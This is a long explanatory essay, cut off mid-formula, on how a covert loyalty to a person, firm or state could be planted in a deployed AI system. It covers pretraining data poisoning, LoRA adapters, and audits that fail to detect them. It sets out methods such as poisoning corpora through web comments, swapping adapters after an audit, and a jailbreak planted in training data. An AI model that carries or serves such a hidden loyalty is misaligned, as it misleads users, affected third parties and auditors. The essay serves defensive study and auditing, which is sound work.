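# Where a covert loyalty can reside in a deployed AI system

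## What is a covert loyalty, and what parts make up a deployed AI system?

A covert loyalty is a deliberately installed, undisclosed tendency of an AI system to advance the interests of a particular person, company, party or state. Much of the literature calls it a secret loyalty and calls the favoured party its principal. The subject spans AI safety and computer security. Civil servants, programmers and analysts now hand much of their work to language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Anyone able to secretly bias a widely used model could therefore influence many decisions at once. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers government officials and foreign adversaries as possible culprits but identifies the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk, because they could have one generation of AI systems build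 the same loyalty into the next. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), which concerns American national security, lists nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents as possible culprits.

Suppose a ministry uses an AI assistant to compare bids for public contracts. Firms A and B both bid to supply hospital beds, and an official asks which bid is better. The assistant favours A by scoring its delivery plan a little generously, dwelling on the gaps in B's warranty, and recommending A in some close cases where an impartial reader would have picked B. Somebody arranged this bias, and neither the ministry nor firm B knows about it.

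### The three-part test

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, also requires that someone caused this on purpose. A covert loyalty therefore needs an identifiable principal, an intention behind the behaviour, and a failure to disclose it to the people it affects. Kwon and colleagues write about models, but the same test works for a whole product, because the official is equally misled whether the slant came from the model or from a document that somebody put in front of it. Many of the cases described below fail one part of the test.

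An auditor can test whether the ministry's assistant has a principal by swapping the names on the bids. The assistant gives a score s(x, n) to a bid with contents x under the name n. The average of s(x, A) − s(x, B) over many bids measures the effect of changing only the name from B to A, and it should be close to zero for an impartial assistant. A positive average could mean that the assistant favours A in particular or a class to which A belongs, such as large domestic firms, so the auditor would also try names C, D and E.

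In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used this kind of control on models they had trained to encourage users towards extreme acts benefiting one politician. In test conversations that met the conditions for the behaviour, it appeared about 70% of the time for the chosen politician and at most once in 100 conversations about others. A version they trained without counterexamples showed the behaviour in 19% of such conversations about other politicians, mostly those from a similar political cluster, and seems to have learned loyalty to a category of politicians.

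The name swap is weak evidence of intention. A model might score A higher because A's name appeared in more flattering articles in its training text. To show that somebody intended the preference, an investigator needs evidence of how it arose, such as an edit to the assistant's instructions or a batch of odd training examples. An employee of the software supplier who admires A could also install the loyalty without A's knowledge.

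Disclosure can be partial. A supplier might tell the ministry, but not the bidders, about a preference. Firm B never uses the assistant, but it has at least as much at stake as the official who does.

### What a covert loyalty is not

Accidental bias has no principal and no intention behind it. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) tested small language models on pairs of documents that supported incompatible answers. A model could detect the disagreement and still answer from only one document, even when its instructions asked it to disclose conflicts. If the documents were bids from A and B, the official would see a confident, one-sided answer much like one a loyalty would produce, even though nobody had chosen which bidder to favor.

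Kwon and colleagues similarly distinguish secret loyalties from emergent misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies that arise in training without anyone intending them. A loyalty has a specific principal, which they think helps defenders because they can test for particular names. They also mention a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, that consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. If so, the case has a candidate principal but lacks the intent that a covert loyalty requires.

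Some allegiances are public. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should generally trust Anthropic more than the businesses that build on Claude, and those businesses more than their users. Anthropic calls all three "principals", meaning parties on whose behalf Claude acts, but the loyalty literature uses the word differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that company's comparable published order of authority. Neither arrangement is a covert loyalty, because anyone can read it and object. A published law telling the ministry to prefer domestic firms wouldn't be covert either, even if A always benefited. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties like these, but that hidden ones need technical work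 because their makers design them to escape such scrutiny.

Confidential instructions fall in between. Anthropic lets a business keep its instructions to Claude private, but wants Claude to acknowledge that they exist if a user asks. The user then knows that there are private instructions, but not whether they favour anyone.

The boundary between covert loyalties and backdoors is less clear. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular trigger. Banerjee and Aarne recount how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later went into the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, which gave users a way past its safety guardrails. Pliny did this on purpose, but the backdoor served anyone who knew about it, so it had no principal. Banerjee and Aarne also imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning a coding assistant's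 training data so that the assistant inserts exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of American software. This backdoor would have a principal and would pass all three parts of the test for a covert loyalty.

Banerjee and Aarne would not call it a secret loyalty. They keep that term for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf across many situations without needing a specific trigger, and they judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to do so. They put deliberate ideological slant in a separate category, which they consider the least worrying because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. Kwon and colleagues use a broader definition, which also covers a slant or a backdoor that someone secretly plants for a government's benefit. This definition suits a whole product better, because a collection of documents can favour A even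 though it cannot scheme.

### How widely a loyalty activates and acts

Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker fixes in advance to the model continuously assessing the situation. Action breadth ranges from a single act that the attacker specified to whatever the model judges useful at the time.

If both the trigger and the action are narrow, the ministry's assistant might add two points to A's score whenever a certain reference number appears in the file, and do nothing unusual otherwise. If the trigger is broad but the action is narrow, it might list A first in every comparison. If the trigger is narrow but the action is broad, the reference number would make the assistant search for any available way to help A, such as softening a summary of A's late deliveries or suggesting that B should supply more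 paperwork. If both are broad, the assistant would look for ways to help A in all its work, including tasks with no obvious connection to the hospital beds.

Lamerton and Roger use a single scale that runs from fixed-trigger backdoors through narrow secret loyalties to broad ones. Their own models are in the middle of it. The loyal behaviour depends on what the user believes and whom it would benefit, and needs no exact phrase. They also trained an ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor under matched conditions, and it worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty took longer to install, which they attribute to the complexity of the behaviour.

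The breadth of a loyalty affects what an auditor can detect. A narrow loyalty leaves most answers unchanged, so the name swap described above will find no difference if the test files lack the trigger. A broad loyalty changes many answers, but each may be defensible on its own, with the bias visible only in the average. Breadth also depends on where the loyalty sits. A simple filter can delete criticism of A from every answer, but it can only delete. Choosing among many ways to help A requires something as flexible as a model.

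### The path of one question

The official sees a text box. Behind it is the serving stack, which is all the software between the user and the model. OpenAI says that its Model Spec describes only the model, and that its products also include custom instructions, memory, monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers.

Suppose the official types "Which bid is better?" into the ministry's app. A contractor built the app and wrote the assistant's instructions, which makes the contractor the operator. The developer is the company that trained the model. If the contractor rents the model, the app sends the question to the developer's machines through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. If the developer has released the model with open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that define it, the contractor can run the model on its own machines.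 Either way, the app may attach things the official did not type, such as earlier messages or saved notes about the user.

Next, a router decides which model or variant will answer. It might send easy questions to a cheaper model, or a fraction of users to a version on trial. According to InfoQ (2025), a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour of 31 August. Two other faults overlapped with it, and Anthropic found that users' reports did not point to any single cause. The faults were accidental, so they were not a covert loyalty, but they are good evidence that parts of the system outside the weights affect what users get.

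Many products then rewrite the question. "Which bid is better?" is a poor search query, so a rewriting step might turn it into "Compare bids A and B for hospital beds on price, delivery and warranty". The official usually doesn't see the new version.

The scaffold, the program that runs the model as an agent, now assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. Near the start is the system prompt, which contains standing instructions, such as to apply the ministry's scoring rules. Tool definitions list the outside functions the model can call, such as a supplier database search, and when to call them. The system also fetches passages from a retrieval corpus, here the bid documents and perhaps past contracts or web pages. All this, together with the rewritten question, becomes one long sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model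 processes.

Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not commands. That separation depends largely on training, since the documents and the genuine instructions reach the model in the same sequence. Some developers also make promises about the instructions themselves. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover a system prompt that a contractor writes for a ministry.

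The context goes into the model, whose weights are the numbers it learned in training. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, the developer or someone else trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. Fine-tuning can change the weights directly, or it can leave them unchanged and produce an adapter, a small separate file of learned numbers that the system adds to the weights. Lamerton and Roger built their loyal models with adapters.

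The model does not produce an answer in one go. For each possible next token i it computes a score z_i, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the system favors high-scoring tokens. Suppose the answer so far reads "The better bid is" and the only possible next tokens are "A" and "B". With equal logits, each has a 50% chance. If the logit for "A" is higher by 1, the chance of "A" is about 73% at T = 1 and about 88% at T = 0.5. A sampling setting that looks neutral can therefore magnify a small bias that came from elsewhere. The system picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next one.

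This step can go wrong without any change to the weights. Another of Anthropic's 2025 faults was in the code for top-k selection, which limits the choice to the k highest-scoring tokens. The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Operators or developers can also steer a model, which means changing its internal activity while it runs. Assefa and Cho found a direction in the internal activity of a small Qwen model that tracked which of two documents its answer relied on. When they pushed the activity along that direction, the model relied on the other document instead.

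Last, an output filter checks the finished answer and passes, alters or blocks it. If the model outputs a tool call instead of an answer, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the context and starts another round. A long task may repeat much of this path dozens of times before the official reads anything.

### The system as a formula

Put together, the path looks like this:

```
answer = filter( decode( weights + adapter ;
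                         system prompt, tool definitions,
                         retrieved text, rewritten question ;
                         steering, sampling settings ) )
```

The router chooses the weights. "Decode" stands for repeatedly calculating logits and choosing tokens. The semicolons separate what the model learned, what it takes in for this question, and how the machines run it. The formula leaves out parts such as memory and the results of earlier tool calls, which are added to the context, and filters that check the question before the model receives it.

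A loyalty to firm A could reside in any of the terms, or in the router, the decoding code or the filter. A weights-only audit examines the model by itself, with the auditor supplying the context and settings, while a whole-system audit examines the answer as the official would receive it.

Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system to include the infrastructure that runs the model as well as its weights and training data, but they regard poisoned training data as the main route of attack and give the others lower priority. That ranking makes sense for a foreign state that wants to subvert a leading developer's model for all its users. Someone who only wants to win one ministry's contracts has easier options. Changing the weights requires access to training or to the files on the server, whereas the contractor can edit the system prompt in an afternoon, and the retrieved text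 changes with every question. Some of that text comes from the bids, including the one firm A wrote.

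## Can text in the pretraining data give a model an allegiance?

Pretraining happens long before a contractor rents a model for the ministry, and much of the text it uses comes from the public web. Anyone who publishes on the web may therefore write a little of the training data without access to the developer's machines. Doing this to change how the model behaves is called data poisoning.

### How a preference gets in

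A model that predicts text well has to reproduce the proportions in the text it learned from. Suppose the training data contain 400 sentences that name either A or B as the more reliable maker of hospital beds, and 300 of them name A. An ideal predictor gives "A" a probability of 75% at that point in such a sentence. In logits, that is a difference of

```
z_A − z_B = ln(300 / 100) ≈ 1.1
```

If A's marketing department publishes another 300 such sentences and all of them reach the training data, the difference rises to ln(600 / 100) ≈ 1.8 and the probability of "A" to about 86%. Real models generalise across wordings and topics, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide, but it suggests why a few documents can matter. The effect of A's sentences depends mainly on how much other text there is about the two firms, and there may not be much even in a large corpus.

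After pretraining, the developer usually fine-tunes the model on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation). Developers can choose this data more carefully than they can choose billions of web pages. Training on it may overwrite what the model learned from the web text, or may leave that learning unchanged because the new data hardly mentions hospital beds.

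### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text an outsider would need to add to the pretraining data to plant a hidden behavior. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on data containing 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few at every size, but 250 were enough even for the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

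The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion:

```
420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%
```

Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, commonly 0.1%. At that rate, poisoning the same model would have taken 260 million tokens. If a roughly constant number of documents is enough, poisoning gets no harder as models grow. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

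Gibberish is not an allegiance, though, because it serves no principal. The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not carry over to preferences. Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so nothing in it contradicts what the poisoned documents teach, whereas text by customers, competitors and the press could contradict poisoned documents about firms A and B. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They also did not test whether the gibberish survives realistic later training. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the switch slowly became less reliable.

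### Preferring one company to another

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) had already tested something closer to an allegiance. Models of up to 7 billion parameters were pretrained on data of which 0.1% was poisoned. In one experiment, the poison was conversations in which an assistant always preferred the same product from a pair, such as HP printers over Epson ones. The bias needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about those products. It persisted after fine-tuning and preference optimisation on clean data. A trigger meant to switch off the model's safety training did not measurably survive the same clean-data training, so persistence seems to depend on which behaviour the poison instils.

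The poison in that experiment went straight into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether text from a stranger would get that far. They looked at comments on web pages, working with stored copies so as not to disturb live sites, and multiplied three estimates:

```
P(included) = P(page carries comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes filters)
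            = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055
            ≈ 0.0013
```

About one in 750 attempts to place a document in the pretraining data would succeed, so placing 250 would take attempts on nearly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting. The estimate comes from one openly published filtering pipeline, and a large developer's filters could be stricter or looser.

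They then measured the effect of such text on models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison favoured one of two rivals: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. It made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and the fine-tuning that followed was clean. The test works much like the name swap an auditor might use on the ministry's assistant. For each question q, they checked whether

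```
log P(answer favouring A | q)  >  log P(same answer with the names swapped | q)
```

and counted how often this held. An impartial model scores about 50%. The table gives the shift towards the favoured company, in percentage points against a clean model of the same size, before and after fine-tuning.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 → +1.8 | +9.5 → +5.5 | +18.6 → +7.4 |
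| 260 million | +6.5 → +4.2 | +15.1 → +2.9 | +19.6 → +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 → +1.5 | +17.6 → +2.7 | +20.7 → +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 → +2.3 | +18.7 → +3.3 | +19.0 → +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the preference is clear. At the highest dose of poison, the largest model favoured the chosen company 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for its clean counterpart. After fine-tuning, little of the preference remains in the two largest models, and a hundredfold increase in poison does not consistently change how much remains. Each score is based on 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, so I would not conclude much from a gap of two or three points.

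The lowest dose for the 1.3-billion-parameter model is roughly 520,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably planted a gibberish trigger in the earlier experiment. That dose moved a preference by 11 points, and ordinary fine-tuning then removed most of the shift.

### What survives later training

Nobody has isolated why the preference lasted in one study and mostly faded in the other. The studies used different models and fine-tuning data.

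In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a result in the opposite direction from those in the table. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on data with at most 0.1% poison, which tied a fixed harmful action to a trigger. They then trained the models to operate a computer as agents, using fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on clean data. The triggered behaviour survived all three stages, and survived better in larger models. Without the trigger, the agents behaved normally and did as well as clean ones on tests of ability. Depending on the trigger, the largest model took the action on between about 10% and 93% of test prompts. These rates favour the attacker, because a prompt counted as a success if the action occurred even once in 32 attempts.

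These findings may be compatible. Clean fine-tuning data contain many balanced answers that could pull a general preference back towards neutral, but the data never contain the trigger, so they don't correct the triggered action. If this is right, a loyalty with a narrow trigger would last longer than a general slant and be harder for an auditor to find.

Text can also affect a model's conduct more broadly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with extra documents about how AI systems behave, which made up about 1% of the data. Each model then chose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of short scenarios. An ordinary model, trained without the extra documents, chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered this rate to 9%, and documents about badly behaved ones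 raised it to 51%. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples still did so 9% of the time.

The bad examples had less predictable effects. When they were included throughout pretraining, the fine-tuned model chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary one, though some versions given such documents late in training remained worse. Text about AI conduct can evidently have a lasting effect, but not always the one its author might want. The scenarios also measured general good behaviour and included no person or company for the model to serve.

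### State media in real training corpora

All these experiments used text that researchers wrote or generated for the purpose. Governments have published persuasive text for much longer, and much of it is already in training data.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from the public web archive Common Crawl. They compared its 189 million documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with this material, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents mentioning particular leaders and political institutions, which matter most when a user asks about Chinese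 politics.

They tested the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on Chinese documents and then giving it standard fine-tuning in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original model did in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

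Waight and colleagues could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they compared answers across languages. Nine assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same political questions, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, and about half the time when the question had nothing to do with China. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in the national language where the press was less free. This last result is a correlation, and the Llama experiment is better evidence of cause, but that experiment used a small model and a concentrated dose of training text.

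A government that scripts newspaper articles is normally trying to persuade its own citizens, and Waight and colleagues believe that the effect on models has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The case has an obvious beneficiary, and the user doesn't learn where the slant came from, but it fails the test for a covert loyalty because nobody appears to have set out to change the model. A government that wanted to change a model could use the same channel, and there is now published evidence that the channel works.

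The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, is a stronger candidate for text published with the intent to influence models. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, DFRLab, judges that the network is almost certainly meant to shape language models' answers. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of an archive that adds around 2 billion items with each release, but it could be a large share of what the archive holds on some minor Russian talking point. The network also reaches chatbots through search results.

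Text in the Common Crawl archive may not end up in a model. DFRLab gave a large Llama model the opening sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model completed the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. In the same test, the model did not reproduce text from another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The sites of a Chinese network called Glassbridge load their articles with JavaScript, which the crawler doesn't run, so the archive had saved empty pages. But press releases on the same sites load without JavaScript, and the model reproduced one of them, from a Chinese state broadcaster, almost word for word. DFRLab could not test the effect of most of the Pravda pages because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before they existed.

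Reciting an article is also different from taking its side. DFRLab argues that full retraining is the only fix once such content is in the weights. That seems too strong, because ordinary fine-tuning removed much of a planted preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

### From a preference to service

A model that tends to name A has a preference, whereas one that works out what would help A in an unfamiliar situation, and does it, is serving A as a principal. Researchers disagree about whether pretraining can contribute much to this second kind of behavior.

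Banerjee (2025), in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, rates pretraining poisoning as a low-plausibility way to give a model a sophisticated loyalty. An outsider can't see how training is going and could probably plant only a basic backdoor. Anything more elaborate would presumably take much more text, which the developer might notice, and later training might remove the loyalty anyway. Planting a loyalty early also gives staff more time to find it. A model partway through pretraining may not be capable enough to adopt a goal that requires planning. Banerjee allows, however, that a simple loyalty could grow into a more elaborate one once the model can reflect on it.

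The opposing argument is that pretraining could play a supporting role. In the discussion under *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor agrees that favouring an entity is quite different from reasoning strategically on its behalf, and that further training would have to supply the drive to do so. But the contributor argues that pretraining could teach the model who the principal is, what it wants and how a loyal agent behaves. Fine-tuning could then instil the drive with fewer and less conspicuous examples.

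The experiments support Banerjee about pretraining on its own. Text in the pretraining data can create a preference or a fixed response to a trigger, but none of these studies used it to produce a model that pursues a principal's interests with judgement. Hu and colleagues planted the most durable behaviour, but they say it is an open question whether anything beyond a memorised string would last as well. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models did respond to the user's situation, but they got their loyalty from fine-tuning.

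Banerjee's expectation that later training would remove the poison's effects has weaker support. It holds for the preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but not for the triggered action or for the effects of the good examples in Tice and colleagues' work.

That last result is also the best evidence for the supporting role, since the models had identical fine-tuning but ended up very different. It still doesn't show that pretraining reduces the amount of fine-tuning needed to create a loyalty. To test that, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in their pretraining text, try to give both the same loyalty, and compare how many fine-tuning examples each needed. Forethought's research agenda lists this kind of priming as a pathway whose feasibility still needs to be investigated. I expect the effect to be small for a major government, which every large model's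 pretraining data already covers extensively, and larger for an obscure supplier of hospital beds.

### Checking the corpus

The ministry can't inspect any of this, because the makers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training data. The developer can inspect its own data, and anyone can do the same for a model whose training data are open.

A developer can start by recording where each document came from, when it entered the corpus and what kind of page it was on. Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of the same page to spot recently added text. An auditor worried about firm A could search for both bidders' names and check whether the praise for A comes from many independent writers or from one passage copied many times. The matching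 of Chinese state media across 189 million documents shows that such a search is practical. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so blocking official websites would miss most of them.

Filtering by content is harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody can read a pretraining corpus document by document, and that text promoting a product is ordinary English with none of the defects automatic filters look for. A filter that searched only for fake conversations would miss plain prose, which can also plant a lasting behaviour. Removing everything favourable to A would take out honest reviews along with the planted ones. Some text written by other models can also pass on traits that no reader could detect in it, an effect called subliminal learning.

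Corpus integrity is the easiest property to check. The developer computes a hash of the corpus after filtering and again before training. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, so matching hashes show that nobody altered the corpus in between, though not that it was clean to begin with. Banerjee recommends such integrity checks, along with read-only access for most employees and approval by more than one person for any edit.

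Developers could also measure their own exposure by adding harmless test backdoors to large training runs and checking which ones survive to the end, as Zhang and colleagues propose. The results would be especially useful because the published experiments stop at models with 13 billion parameters and simplify the training that follows pretraining.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) sets out how records of this kind would fit with audits of the finished model. Its main worry is about future systems that can do AI research at expert level, because a loyal one could tamper with its successors. It proposes contests in which a red team poisons the training data and a blue team tries to detect or remove the result, with whichever side is losing allowed to improve its methods. The contests come in versions that match how secure a company is:

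- **Plan A:** the company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model or its prompt, audits the trained model, and keeps tamper-proof records of all the data that went into it.
- **Plan B:** it does the same but keeps no such records.
- **Plan C:** it only audits the trained model.

The company can use the records to filter the data before training and, afterwards, to decide what to test. If the corpus contains a strange cluster of articles praising A, the auditors know which name to swap. Without records they have to guess, and Forethought expects that Plan B would ultimately fail to reliably prevent catastrophic poisoning. It would still put about 55% of research effort into Plan B and 40% into Plan A, because Plan B is the situation companies will most likely be in if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

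Forethought suspects that the leading companies are currently at Plan C. An attacker inside such a company would have little reason to tamper with web pages and corpora, because fine-tuning a copy of the model and swapping it for the one that passed the audit would probably be easier.

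## Can fine-tuning or a small add-on file carry one?

Fine-tuning can give a model a covert loyalty, and researchers have built small add-on files that carry one. Whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses all the training examples. For the ministry's assistant, that could be the developer, the contractor, or anyone with access to their files. According to *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Microsoft's guide for its cloud customers, one job takes minutes to hours.

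Each training example pairs a prompt x with a desired answer y. Training adjusts the weights to make the desired answers more probable:

```
maximise   Σ (over examples)  Σ (over tokens t)   log P(y_t | x, earlier tokens of y)
```

Suppose the contractor fine-tunes the assistant on 2,000 old bid comparisons by the ministry's analysts. The model learns to compare bids as the analysts did, so if their comparisons favour A, it learns to favour A too. That bias is a covert loyalty only if somebody arranged it.

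### What an adapter is

Most of a model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. At each step the model multiplies a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, by a matrix W. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W, so each customised model is as large as the original.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It leaves W as it is and learns a separate update ΔW, which is the product of two thin matrices:

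```
ΔW = B A

full update, 4,096 × 4,096:            16,777,216 numbers
B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096):        131,072 numbers   (0.78%)
```

The number 16 is the rank. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, and the update adds b × (a · x) to the model's internal activity. The product a · x measures how strongly some pattern is present in x, and the adapter adds b in proportion. A rank-16 update is the sum of 16 such responses. An adapter usually contains a pair of thin matrices for each of many layers, so the combined effect can be complex.

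On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method shrank the file for one customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, instead of 35 terabytes for full copies. Models using these small files did about as well on standard tests as fully fine-tuned ones, so an auditor can't dismiss one of the files because of its size. Microsoft uses the method for the models its customers fine-tune.

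### Narrow loyalties in small files

Lamerton and Roger built their loyal adapters for Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The loyalty worked about equally well at all three sizes. They then measured how much an auditor would need to know to find the loyalty.

Five standard black-box techniques, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, detected nothing when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or even when the auditor knew the condition that activates this loyalty. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and most of the techniques still found nothing.

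An automated auditing agent did little better. Its scores began to separate loyal models from ordinary ones only when it was given both the name and the activating condition. Even then, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, because a weak model complies with many extreme requests. An auditor therefore needs an untrained model for comparison.

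Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible principal under every plausible condition, but the cost rises quickly. With 50 names, 40 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need

```
50 × 40 × 20 = 40,000 conversations
```

Monitoring the training data worked better. Another language model read 100 random conversations from each training set and scored how worrying each one was. In the set with the smallest share of planted conversations, three received the top score, and one of those was planted. In a set with four times that share, five of the top seven were planted. A human reviewer would have needed to read only a few conversations to find one that called for an investigation.

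That success probably depends on the content of the planted conversations, which encouraged extreme acts that stand out in any training set. A reviewer might have to compare hundreds of bid comparisons before noticing that they describe A's delivery plan slightly too favorably. The audits may also understate what can be detected, because each technique had only 30 attempts per model and level of knowledge, and Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that examine a model's internal activity.

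In *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, xero91 later published ten adapters with covert loyalties from a hackathon, all for the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their undisclosed principals include countries, companies, a political leader and an AI executive. Each comes with a matching adapter that has no loyalty, so that researchers can test detection methods against a known answer. The best black-box detection rate for each loyal adapter ranged from 20% to 80%. Because the loyalties are in the adapters, an auditor who examined only the shared Qwen model would not find them.

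### One base model, many adapters

An operator can keep an adapter as a separate file and load it alongside the original model, or merge it by adding its update, BA, to the original weights, W, and saving the result as a new model. The merged model is the same size as the original and just as fast, and there is no separate file for an auditor to find. But an auditor who also has the original can subtract its weights from the merged ones to recover the update, apart from rounding.

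Leaving the adapter unmerged means calculating its contribution afresh for each request. For a customer u, the model computes

```
output = W x + B_u A_u x
```

The first term uses the same weights for every customer, so one copy of the base model can serve many of them. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a server that keeps thousands of adapters in ordinary memory and copies them to the graphics processor as requests arrive. The processor calculates W x for a whole batch of requests together and adds each customer's own term separately. The ministry's question and a hospital's question can therefore go through the same base model at the same moment but be answered by what are effectively different models.

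Large companies work this way. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) analysed a week of traffic at an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in service. Five of them handled over 70% of requests, while each of the others received well under 1%.

An audit of the base model examines only its weights, W. If the base model is impartial between A and B but the ministry's adapter raises the logit for A, the official's assistant will favour A, and even the most careful audit of the base model will not detect the preference. Auditing the five busiest adapters as well would cover most of the traffic in Jaiswal and colleagues' data, but a single ministry's adapter would probably be among the thousand others.

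The adapter can also change after the audit and before a user asks a question. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a documentation page for an open-source serving program, explains that a request selects an adapter by giving its name in place of the model's. If the administrator allows it, someone can load a new adapter while the server is running, or replace an existing one and keep its name. This helps developers who update a model continuously, but the page warns against run-time loading in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted.

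Auditing the base model is still worthwhile, because if auditors find no loyalty in W, they can concentrate on an update less than a hundredth the size of W.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. An auditor who reads the fine-tuning data may therefore miss the trait.

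Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only answers made up of numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of them. Then they asked the student for its favourite animal. When the teacher's favourite was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with Qwen's standard system prompt.

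A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' explanation shows why a shared base model matters. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the number lists respond to each weight. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one training step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error and step size η, moves by

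```
Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

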